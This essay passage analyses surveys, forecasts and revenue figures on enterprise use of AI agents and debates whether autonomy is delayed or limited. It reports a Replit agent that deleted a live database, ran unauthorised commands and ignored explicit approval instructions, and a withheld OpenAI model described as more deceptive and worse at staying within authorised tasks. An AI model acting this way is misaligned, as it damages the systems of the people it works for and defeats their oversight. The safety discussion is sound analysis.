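Surveys about human approval of agents' actions agree more closely than surveys about agents in production. eWeek's *85% Reject an AI Boss* reports on the 2026 AI Engineering Survey, which had 1,053 responses. Of the teams that used agents, 90% let them write data, but 65% required a person's involvement and only 25% gave them full autonomy. Dynatrace found that people verified 69% of agents' decisions and that 13% of respondents relied exclusively on fully autonomous agents. In a July 2025 survey of 603 business leaders, reported by Fortune (2025), only 6% fully trusted agents to run core business processes, while 43% trusted them only with limited or routine tasks.

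| What companies do | Share | Of whom |
|---|---|---|
| Use AI at all | about 20% | all US firms, May 2026 |
| Pilot agents | 85% | large companies, Cisco |
| Have agents in production | 5% | large companies, Cisco |
| Let agents write data with full autonomy | 25% | engineering teams that use agents |

The surveys in the table cover different groups, so the table doesn't show one group of companies dropping out at each stage. Engineers who answer a survey about AI engineering, for example, are far ahead of the average firm. The surveys' sponsors also matter. Dynatrace, which sells software for monitoring computer systems, concludes that companies need more monitoring. The automation company Workato and Amazon's cloud business paid for the 603-leader survey.

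### Did companies lose trust in agents in August 2026?

The technology publication VentureBeat asks more narrowly in its surveys whether a company would let an agent change its live systems if automated tests had approved the change and nobody had reviewed it. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports that the share of companies with autonomous agents that either allowed this for some changes or were building towards it within a year fell from 75% in July 2026 to 56% in August. The share that expected to keep human review for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

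VentureBeat had 108 respondents in July, according to Renascence's *85% of companies burned by an AI mistake are racing to cut* (2026), and 140 in August. In August, 16% had no autonomous agents. If the share was the same in July, the comparison is between about 91 companies with agents in July and 118 in August. For random samples of that size, the 95% confidence interval for the fall would run from about 6 to 32 percentage points, so chance alone would be unlikely to explain it.

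But the samples weren't random, because each month's respondents were a separate group of VentureBeat readers and panel members who chose to answer. Plumb notes that 53% of August's respondents had the final say on buying AI, against 44% in July, and that support for unreviewed changes fell among these decision-makers too, from 88% to 61%. Their larger share should have slightly raised the August figure, since they favored autonomy more than other respondents in both months. But the two groups may well have differed in other ways. The share using OpenAI's own evaluation tools rose from 31% to 59% over the same month. More than a quarter of companies are unlikely to have adopted the same vendor's tools within weeks, so August's respondents probably came from rather different companies.

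VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap*, an earlier survey in the series, covered 157 companies in June and helps show what may have changed by August. It apparently includes companies without agents, so the August figures below include them too.

| Unreviewed changes to live systems | June | August |
|---|---|---|
| Already allow some | 34% | 27% |
| Building towards it within a year | 33% | 20% |
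| Rule it out for the foreseeable future | 22% | 35% |

The fall in companies that already allowed such changes is small enough to be chance, but the fall in those that planned to allow them is larger than chance would usually produce. Any real change was therefore mostly in plans, which managers can revise in a month. There is little sign that companies withdrew autonomy they had already granted.

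Companies had reason to be cautious. In August, 61% of those that test AI before release said that an agent or AI feature had passed their tests and then failed in front of customers during the past year, up from about half in June and July. Yet Renascence reports that the companies that had suffered such failures by July were moving faster than others to remove human review. One likely reason is that companies with more agents have more chances of a failure and also save more by automating their reviews.

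### Where the 95% figure comes from

The claim that 95% of corporate AI pilots bring no return comes from *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025), a report by Project NANDA at MIT. Between January and June 2025 the researchers interviewed people at 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at four conferences and reviewed more than 300 publicly announced AI projects.

The report gives the figure in several versions. Its summary begins with 95% of organisations getting "zero return". Shortly afterwards, 5% of pilots are extracting millions in value, and 5% of organisations have got task-specific AI tools into production. In Fortune's coverage, Estrada (2025) described the successful 5% as pilot programmes that achieved rapid revenue acceleration, and gave the number of interviews as 150. The underlying chart shows the share of organisations that reached each stage:

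| Type of AI | Investigated | Piloted | Successfully implemented |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose, such as ChatGPT | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Built for a specific task | 60% | 20% | 5% |

The 95% includes the 40% of organisations that never looked at a task-specific tool and another 40% that looked but never ran a pilot. A quarter of the organisations that piloted a task-specific tool succeeded, compared with four-fifths of those that piloted a general-purpose one.

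Even the one-in-four success rate for pilots is very uncertain. If the chart describes the 52 organisations interviewed, about ten piloted a task-specific tool and two or three succeeded. Three successes out of ten would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from 7% to 65%, and the way the researchers found their participants adds further uncertainty. Challapally and colleagues call the figures only "directionally accurate".

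The researchers also defined success strictly. They counted a task-specific tool as successful only if users or executives had remarked on a marked and sustained effect on productivity or profit. A tool that saved everyone ten minutes a day might have failed this test. So might a tool with real benefits that nobody could measure, a problem that a head of procurement described to the researchers.

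The report is even weaker as evidence against agents, because most of the tools it criticises were not agents. Challapally and colleagues blame the failures on software that doesn't remember feedback or adapt to a company's way of working, and recommend agents with memory instead. NANDA develops technical standards for agents, so it has an interest in that conclusion. The report supports the more modest claim that in early 2025 many companies were trying custom AI tools and few could point to a large benefit.

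### Gartner's forecast of cancelled projects

The research and consulting firm Gartner (2025) predicted in a June press release that companies would cancel more than 40% of agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear business value or inadequate risk controls. The release gives no method for the forecast. It cites a January 2025 poll of 3,412 Gartner webinar attendees, 19% of whom said their organisations had invested significantly in agents, but the poll had no question about cancellations.

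Gartner's 40% figure is therefore an expert guess, and nobody can check it until the end of 2027. Gartner supported it with an estimate that only about 130 of the thousands of companies selling agents had real ones, while others had relabeled chatbots and older automation software as agents. When a buyer cancels one of these relabeled products, the cancellation is little evidence about real agents.

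In the same release, Gartner predicted that agents would make at least 15% of day-to-day work decisions autonomously by 2028, up from none in 2024. Anyone who trusts its forecast of cancellations should presumably give this one some weight too. The two are compatible, since a company could cancel four of its ten agent projects and continue with the other six.

Salesforce's experience shows how misleading a count of cancellations could be. *Agentic AI early adopters have failed, pivoted, and learned these 3 lessons* (Lazzaro, 2026) reports that the company, which sells agents and also uses them internally, went from hundreds of agents to a few that it expected to bring specific benefits. Gartner could count that as a cancellation rate of well over 90%. Yet every department now has work that involves agents, according to Andy White, who oversees the internal use of Salesforce's products.

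### What AI companies' revenue shows

Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17 billion a year later, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026). OpenAI took in $10 billion in the same quarter, almost three times as much as a year earlier, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (November 2026). This growth would be surprising if nearly all corporate AI projects were worthless, since one would expect customers to stop paying.

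Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in a year, while the share of firms using AI grew far less, so much of the increase probably came from customers who were already using AI and began using much more. That is hard to reconcile with a 95% failure rate, unless a great many companies are wrong about what they are buying. They could be wrong to some extent, since the developers in METR's 2025 trial kept using a tool that had apparently slowed them down.

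Revenue is much weaker evidence of autonomy. A company whose programmers approve every change pays the same price for the model as one where nobody reviews the changes. Where customers pay for use, vendors also earn money from failed attempts, so an agent that needs five attempts at a task on average brings in five times as much as one that succeeds on the first.

Demand may also be growing more slowly than the yearly figures suggest. Anthropic's quarterly growth slowed from about 144% to 47%. Fortune reported in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (December 2026) that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion, roughly unchanged in two months, although OpenAI says it is growing rapidly. Both companies made operating losses in the third quarter, and some customers might leave if prices rose to cover full costs.

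### One agent that paid off and one that did damage

Freeport-McMoRan, an international mining company, chose frequent, laborious tasks that depend on data for its agents. Its sales invoices fit because the price of each load depends on the by-products in the material. Lazzaro reports that agents processed about $500 million of invoices for one product line in six months. The company's chief information officer, Bert Odinet, says the savings were significant, and Freeport plans to extend the system to other products. It sets specific targets for every process it gives to agents, and so far it is introducing agents in only about ten areas.

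In July 2025, an agent made by the coding company Replit deleted a live database with records of 1,206 executives, according to Splunk's *How To Benchmark Autonomous AI Agents Effectively*. The agent had also run commands without authorisation and violated explicit instructions to get a person's approval.

The agent was unreliable, but it was able to destroy the database only because it had the access to do so. The approval requirement was an instruction, which works only if the agent obeys it. If the agent had worked on a copy, or if its account had lacked permission to delete live data, the same mistake would have done little damage. A company that deploys an agent too unreliable to follow such an instruction is therefore deciding both which model to use and what that model can access.

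### Which obstacles would better models remove?

Errors are the obstacle most likely to shrink as models improve. According to The Executive Brief's *Enterprises aren’t failing models*, 24% of the 132 technology leaders in VentureBeat's May survey said the main technical reason that agents failed to reach production or expand was errors that spread unnoticed from step to step. Longer time horizons suggest that such errors are becoming rarer.

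A company also has to know that errors have become rarer, and many can't tell. Pogorelec (2026), in *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations*, reports that 62% of IT professionals use agents to diagnose outages but 56% cannot measure the quality of the output. In VentureBeat's June survey, 51% of companies monitored only whether their agents were running, and 23% monitored whether the answers were right. If an agent's error rate fell from 5% to 0.5%, most of these companies would have no good way to find out, so they would have little reason to stop checking. They could fix this today by recording how often reviewers overrule the agent.

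A more reliable model can lower costs because it needs fewer attempts, but switching to it takes extra engineering work. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) describes an October survey in which 47% of respondents said their company had replaced the model in a working AI system during the past year. Of these, 70% needed at least a few weeks of extra engineering, 36% needed more than a month, and only 13% found the switch almost effortless. Faster progress adds to the work because a company that wants the best model has to switch every few months.

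Poor data is mostly a problem inside the company. In a Gartner (2025) survey of marketing technology leaders, half said their organisations lacked the technical systems and data that agents need. Suppose a customer's address differs between the sales and billing systems. A better agent may notice the conflict and could even help clean up the records, but it can't deduce which address is right if nobody has recorded that.

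Security can become more pressing as agents improve, because a more capable agent with the same access can do more harm if an attacker takes control of it. VentureBeat's *Where enterprise AI agent governance hasn't caught up* reports more security incidents at companies whose agents share the passwords and keys that give access to other systems. When several agents use one login, each can reach everything that any of them needs, and investigators may not be able to tell which one caused a problem. The remedy is to give each agent its own narrow permissions, which companies can do whatever model they use.

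Who is liable for an agent's errors is also largely a matter of choice. Deccan Chronicle's *57% of Enterprises Deploy GenAI, but Just 15% Have Purpose-Built AI Testing* (2026) covers a study of 101 American technology and quality leaders, in which 37% of companies running AI in production had no named function accountable for its quality. Fewer errors would make liability less urgent, but someone would still have to answer for the errors that remain. A bank could require a named manager to approve every large loan even if an agent made fewer bad loans than its staff did, and courts, regulators or insurers could insist on the same rule.

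An unclear purpose is a failure of management, and it may become more common as better models make more projects look possible. White says Salesforce "chased too much all at once". The technology services company Kyndryl spent its first year counting agents, then stopped because the count was a poor measure of their usefulness. Some companies also expect changes they aren't ready for. In a Deloitte survey of 501 American managers and executives whose organisations were all at least piloting agents, 74% expected nearly half of business processes to be redesigned around agents within four years, but only 16% said they were prepared.

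If errors fell sharply tomorrow, companies would probably remove many checks on routine work, at least where they could measure the improvement, but they would keep others on purpose. Dynatrace's respondents expect that in the long run people will still be involved in about 60% of agents' work in business applications and half of it in IT and customer support. These are guesses from a monitoring company's survey, but they suggest that many managers don't see human approval as temporary.

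### When OpenAI withheld a model

Developers face the same choice before they sell a model. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (September 2026) that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to The Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do.

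That second fault is what makes an agent dangerous to leave alone, as the deleted database shows, and it appeared in a newer model from a leading laboratory. Companies therefore can't assume that each new model will be safer to leave unsupervised than the last. OpenAI held the model back even though it had a strong commercial reason to release it on time, with Anthropic's revenue growing faster than its own. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, so the decision delayed its next flagship by weeks.

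## Have agents reached a limit, or are they only late?

Agents look late on work that a program can check, because their results keep improving. Language models may have reached a limit on work that requires learning on the job, but several of the best-known people who think so are building other kinds of AI to get past it. Even if agents are only late, autonomous AI isn't inevitable, because people would also have to want agents that act unsupervised, and competition and law would have to allow or favour them.

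### What language models may lack

*A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that Yann LeCun regards large language models as a dead end and left Meta to work on a different kind of AI at his start-up, AMI. In Seoul in October, according to IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), he repeated that language models suit programming and mathematics, but said that most information about the physical world is much harder to predict than language. A teenager learns to drive in a few hours, yet nobody has built a car that can drive itself everywhere. LeCun wants to build "world models" that learn physical laws and causes, so that an AI can predict what an action will do.

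This argument is stronger for robots than for office work, where an agent can often try an action on a copy instead of predicting its result.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, bases his argument on their unreliability. In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, published in November, Marcus (2026) allowed that models may be improving but doubted that they would improve fast enough to justify the trillions that companies are investing. He pointed to falling share prices, including a 29% drop in six months at Nvidia, but admitted that high valuations had lasted much longer than he expected. He also wrote that some future AI may do better. If investors lose patience, progress will slow, but that would lengthen the delay without limiting what the technology can do.

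A more specific possible limit is that agents lack continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience on the job. Suppose the programmer at the web shop tells an agent on Monday that the warehouse closes early on Fridays. A new employee would remember this and hundreds of similar facts, and be far more useful after six months. A language model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training, normally stay the same while it works. It can keep notes, but they may omit something it later needs. In 2025 Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving the next one written instructions.

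The obvious remedy is to retrain the model on each day's work, but this has side effects. *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, by 张, reports a discussion hosted by Patel in which Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at Baseten, described them. After hundreds of small updates, the usual methods of training on examples cause catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses general abilities it learned earlier. Reinforcement learning changes the weights much less, so it preserves those abilities better but adds little new knowledge.

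Researchers disagree about how hard this is to fix. According to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, thinks language models represent about a quarter of intelligence but calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with a different training algorithm. He has co-founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. The three researchers in Patel's discussion expected developers to shorten the time between model releases from three months to a week, a day and eventually an hour, at which point the researchers would consider the problem solved.

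Patel himself no longer expects the missing ability to hold AI back for long. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he still says that its absence makes today's models less productive, and that people who think a system like GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work are "totally wrong". But in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year he would have said that superintelligence was most of a decade away. He changed his mind after seeing how fast AI improved at work whose results can be checked. He now thinks that AI will soon do AI research as well as the best people, and that this will compress a great deal of progress into a single year.

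Patel's forecast depends on whether AI can invent what it lacks. O'Neill raised the possibility that progress will stall because it needs a fundamentally new method that current AI can't help to find. Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, takes a middle position. He expects models to become superhuman within a few years at the engineering behind large training runs, which would make experiments much easier, but he doesn't expect this to make models "dramatically different in nature". Some evidence supports Lambert. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) reports that when agents tried to do open-ended research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected their papers. However, those papers came from the agents of 2026, and Patel's forecast is about later ones.

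### Late because the technology is unfinished

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Patel in October 2025 that the industry should talk about a "decade of agents" rather than a year of agents. He said that agents lacked continual learning and couldn't use computers well enough, and guessed that solving such problems would take about ten years. At the time, the longest time horizon METR had reported was a little over two hours.

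Karpathy's list of the abilities agents lack overlaps with what people who believe in a limit say is missing. He differs from LeCun mainly in expecting researchers to supply those abilities by improving the present systems. He based his ten-year estimate on intuition from long experience in the field, not on a calculation.

People who extrapolate trends usually expect agents sooner. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario AI 2027, forecasts when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for this from late 2029 to mid-2028. Ajeya Cotra, in Planned Obsolescence (2026), gave a 10% chance that AI would do all AI research and development without people by the end of 2026. She thought this was much more likely in the following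 three to five years, but said she could no longer find a solid trend that ruled it out sooner.

Forecasters who extrapolate from trends can still disagree by a decade or more. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) introduces a debate between Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize. Kokotajlo put the chance that AI would be more competent than any human expert before 2029 at over 50%, and Erdil put it at around 20%. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

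It is hard to decide which trend to extend. When Epoch AI tested different curves on its three accelerating measures, the best predictions came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Scores for the reasoning models jumped once and then rose two to three times as fast. A forecast that extended the earlier line would have been far too low, because developers changed how they trained and ran their models.

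O'Neill made a similar point about Moore's law, the long, steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip. That smooth curve depended on many separate inventions. If AI progress is like this, the trend already reflects the regular discovery of new methods, and continual learning may be the next one. This is a good reason to lean towards the view that agents are late rather than at a limit, although past inventions don't guarantee that the next will arrive on time.

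The boundary between a limit and a delay depends on what "progress of the present kind" means. The lack of continual learning may well be a limit if the phrase means more training with today's methods, but it is probably a delay if the phrase includes inventing new methods at the usual rate. LeCun and Karpathy could therefore agree about every experiment on today's models while one calls the problem a limit and the other calls it a delay.

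### Late because organisations change slowly

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect the longest delay to come after the technology works. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, compares AI with electricity and the internet and rejects the picture of AI as a separate, highly autonomous species. They call AI "normal" but still consider it important. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) writes, "We're not AI skeptics," and puts AI on the scale of the industrial revolution.

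Their argument separates several stages that forecasts often merge. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people start using them, and organisations rearrange their work around them. A better model speeds up the early stages, but the later ones depend on how fast people can change habits, contracts and rules. For example, AI may find a promising drug in a week, but the clinical trials will still take years. Kapoor and colleagues use this example as the start of an analysis, in which the next question is whether regulators could speed up trials without making them less safe.

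Bad news about models is weak support for the view that AI is a normal technology. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, told readers who had come round to the view out of disappointment with GPT-5 that they might not have understood it. By November 2026, Kapoor and colleagues expected capabilities to keep improving quickly and still thought organisations would set the pace of change.

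Narayanan said in July that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has doubled could be an early sign of such a discontinuity. Narayanan takes the possibility seriously but argues that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work, because the later stages would remain. Kapoor and colleagues also see a growing gap between checkable and open-ended tasks, which would make progress on checkable tasks a poor guide to self-improvement.

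If organisations are the main obstacle, companies built around agents from the start should pull ahead of older ones that use the same models. If the models are the obstacle, both should get stuck at the same tasks. Most of the evidence on adoption doesn't compare old and new companies, so it can't yet separate the two explanations. In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (How to Think About Technology, 2026), the historian of technology Lee Vinsel writes that people are taking up generative AI "in the most normal way imaginable".

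### Why electricity and computers paid off late

*The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), by the economic historian Paul David, is the classic account of a technology that took decades to raise productivity. Thomas Edison opened his first central power stations in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share passed half only around 1920, and factory productivity grew much faster in the 1920s.

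The delay came largely from the layout of factories. A steam engine turned a long shaft that drove every machine by belts, so owners packed the machines close to the shaft in buildings several storeys high. Many first replaced the steam engine with one big electric motor and kept the shafts and belts, which saved little. The large gains came when each machine had its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, put them in cheaper single-storey buildings, and stop one machine without stopping the rest. But few owners wanted to tear down a working factory, so they often waited until it wore out. Electricity also became cheaper in the meantime.

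A company that adds agents to a process designed for people resembles a factory that switched from steam to electric power but kept its old belts. Programmers produce more code, but it waits for the same reviewers and release meetings as before. Companies can redesign software work faster than they can rebuild a factory, so the delay before productivity gains appear could be much shorter this time.

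Computers had a similar history. In 1987, the economist Robert Solow wrote that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." American labour productivity grew by about 1.5% a year from the early 1970s to the mid-1990s, then by nearly 3% a year for about a decade. Many economists credit computers with a large part of the increase.

Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explain in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021) why productivity can seem to fall before it rises. Much of what a company needs to use a new technology is intangible, such as better procedures, cleaner data and trained staff. National statistics count the wages spent creating these assets but largely leave out the assets themselves.

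Suppose a company's 100 employees produce 100 units a year:

- The company buys agents and has 10 employees spend the year redesigning its work. The other 90 produce 90 units.
- The statistics show 100 employees and 90 units, so productivity seems to have fallen by 10%. If they counted the new procedures as output worth 10 units, it would be unchanged.
- The next year, all 100 employees use the new procedures and produce 120 units. Productivity seems to have jumped by a third from its low point.
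- The jump is partly a return on the first year's redesign, which the statistics never counted as capital. They understate productivity growth at first and overstate it later.

Measured productivity dips and then climbs in a rough J shape. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that American productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official figure once they included intangible investment related to computer hardware and software.

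The J-curve can explain disappointing results from a technology that will pay off, but productivity also falls when a company spends a year redesigning its work around a useless technology. An early drop in productivity therefore doesn't show which kind of technology the company has adopted. The historical comparison also has a selection effect. Economists study electricity and computers because they succeeded, but many other technologies disappointed people early and never improved.

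The history is also about productivity, not autonomy. Electric motors made factories far more productive, but people still ran them. Ten years from now, agents could likewise be making work far more productive while people still approve what they do.

### How good have the forecasts been?

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. He found that superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) and the general public had underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and Todd thinks anyone who assumed their six-month predictions would take six to eighteen months would have done well.

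| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, at the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | reached in spring 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help at the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
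| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | about 2054 (median AI researcher) | September 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for the two tests were higher than most people's. The 2054 date comes from a December 2024 survey in which more than 1,000 researchers answered questions about problems such as the Millennium Prize problems. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few who predicted this, and Marcus called his prediction "pure fantasy".

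The Forecasting Research Institute's panel may be repeating the mistake. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected METR's longest 80% horizon, then 1.5 hours, to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. The panel answered in April and May. On May 8, before the survey had closed, METR reported 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Claude Mythos.

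The median expert also expected an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030. To grow from 1.5 hours to eight by then, the horizon would have to double only every 18 to 23 months, whereas even METR's original estimate was a doubling every seven months. These experts were therefore predicting a sharp slowdown, although superforecasters expected the horizon to reach eight hours by 2028.

The panel's dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI) are much later. It defined AGI as AI that beats professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their valuable non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which each group considered 80% likely, so the experts' answers imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050. These later dates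 could be consistent with fast progress on METR's tasks, since a single occupation in which AI lagged would delay AGI under this definition.

Todd's results are strong evidence against the view that progress had run out in 2025. They are also a reason to trust a panel less when it predicts a slowdown without a clear cause. But they don't show that today's forecasts are too low. Many of the misses share a cause. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so people like Todd guessed somewhere between the old trend and the new one. The new trend held, which made all of those guesses too low, so the table has fewer independent mistakes than rows. Todd says he had corrected the error by the end of 2025 and that his later forecasts were more accurate.

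Forecasters also made their largest errors where answers are easiest to check. They were much closer on how often people use AI at work, and most of them correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. None of the forecasts in the table covers how often agents act without approval, so the record is better evidence of what AI can do than of whether it will be autonomous.

Other forecasters expected faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had moved at about 65% of the pace in their own scenario, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. They had expected a score of 85% on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best model scored 74.5%. *A visualization of changing agi timelines* (2026) shows that in 2025 both men moved their forecast dates for general AI later,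 and in 2026 they moved them earlier again. They were responding to evidence, but revisions in both directions within two years mean that their dates deserve wide margins.

### Would a delay make autonomy inevitable?

Even if agents can do most office work without help by 2035, as optimists about capability expect, autonomy would be inevitable only if buyers also preferred unsupervised agents. In *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, Unger and Narayanan (2026) argue that developers could instead design AI for people to work with. They propose "white box" agents that show their sources, assumptions and intermediate steps, so that a person can step in partway through a task.

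Unger and Narayanan illustrate this with coding agents. Today's agents write source code, which programmers can read and change, partly because they learned from huge public collections of it. If open-source software had never existed, developers might have trained agents to produce finished programs that nobody could read. Such agents would have replaced programmers more than they helped them, even if they were no more capable than today's. So the amount of work an agent leaves for people depends partly on its design and training data.

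But their proposal is a minority position, as they admit, and economic incentives favour automation. A readable agent also makes it easier for a manager to decide that nobody needs to read its work. Their example shows that an alternative exists, but not whether enough customers would pay for it.

Companies that keep human approval would also have to lose out to competitors that drop it. This is likely in high-frequency share trading, but much less so for hospital drug orders or where customers pay to have a responsible person. A rule requiring every company in a market to keep human approval removes much of the pressure to drop it, because no company loses business to a rival by obeying. Competition from abroad can bring that pressure back.

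Finally, governments would have to be unable or unwilling to intervene. After a serious incident at Anthropic in October, Marcus (2026) called for companies to withdraw such agents until they can fix them, as they would a car with defective brakes (*We must recall open-ended AI agents with internet access from the market*). Law and politics can also hold back machines that work well. Kapoor and colleagues complain about resistance to self-driving cars, which they say are safer than human drivers. Airliners have been able to land themselves since the 1960s, but American rules still require two pilots on an airline flight. The comparison is imperfect because landing is only part of a pilot's job, but the rule would not end as soon as a computer could do the rest.

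The probabilities of these premises multiply. To use invented numbers, if there is a 90% chance that agents become capable, and an 80% chance that each of the other three conditions holds given the ones before it, the chance that all four hold is 46%. Someone can therefore be confident about capability and still think that widespread autonomy has no better than an even chance.

Erdil co-wrote the essay arguing that the future of AI is already written. Yet in Patel's summary of the November debate, he and Kokotajlo agreed that the world needs a plan, and that it makes sense to stop antagonising China if a global treaty will be needed. Erdil could hold both views if he believes that people can influence how safely full automation arrives but not whether it does. But a treaty strong enough to control how it arrives could probably also postpone it for a long time.

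A delay gives governments time to act, but it may also make action harder. Once companies have redesigned their work around agents, as factories did around electric motors, they would have to pay for another redesign to remove them. Restrictions will therefore cost the least before the benefits of agents are obvious, but fewer voters will see a reason for restrictions then.

### What a delay means for AI safety

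One use for the extra time is to build powerful AI that isn't an agent. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and colleagues proposed a system called Scientist AI. One part would form theories to explain what it observes, and another would use those theories to answer questions, with a probability for each answer. The system would have no goals of its own. Scientists could use it for research, and it could also act as a guardrail for agents. If the web shop's agent wanted to delete old customer records, Scientist AI would estimate the chance of serious harm, and the guardrail would block the action if that chance was above a set threshold.

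This work needs time, because developers already have capable agents and nobody has shown that Scientist AI can match them. It may also need rules, because a company could turn a very good predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would best achieve a goal and carrying out the answer. Gwern's argument that buyers prefer agents also applies here, so a safe design could lose in the market even if it is ready in time.

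A different kind of plan relies on agents staying weak. A developer might argue that its model can't carry out a harmful scheme lasting a month because it fails at most tasks of that length. That argument stops working once the model can complete such tasks. At the rates METR has measured, 50% horizons would grow from a work week to a working month in 7 to 14 months. Horizons on real work are shorter, so the argument would hold for somewhat longer, but it would still fail once agents improved enough.

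Unreliability also protects against harm less well than it protects jobs, because an agent can become dangerous well before it becomes dependable. A company that handles refunds needs an agent that almost never fails, but an attacker who can easily try again needs only one success. An agent with a 5% chance of success per attempt would succeed at least once in 50 independent attempts 92% of the time. The true figure would be lower, because real attempts tend to fail in the same way.

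The cause of the delay also affects how much time there is to prepare. If organisations are slow to adopt agents, the public has time to adapt, but laboratories don't. They use their newest models in their own research long before most companies do, so they need safety measures in place before the rest of the economy does. If agents are held back by a missing ability such as continual learning, a single discovery could improve many of them within months, and a plan that assumes gradual progress would leave little time to respond.

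A true limit on language models would not be entirely reassuring either. Sutton wants agents that never stop learning, and LeCun wants AI that can predict the results of its actions, which would make it better at planning. Much of today's safety testing takes place on a finished model before release and depends on its weights staying the same afterwards. An agent that learns on the job could pass every test in January and behave differently by March, so its developer would have to keep testing it for as long as anyone used it.
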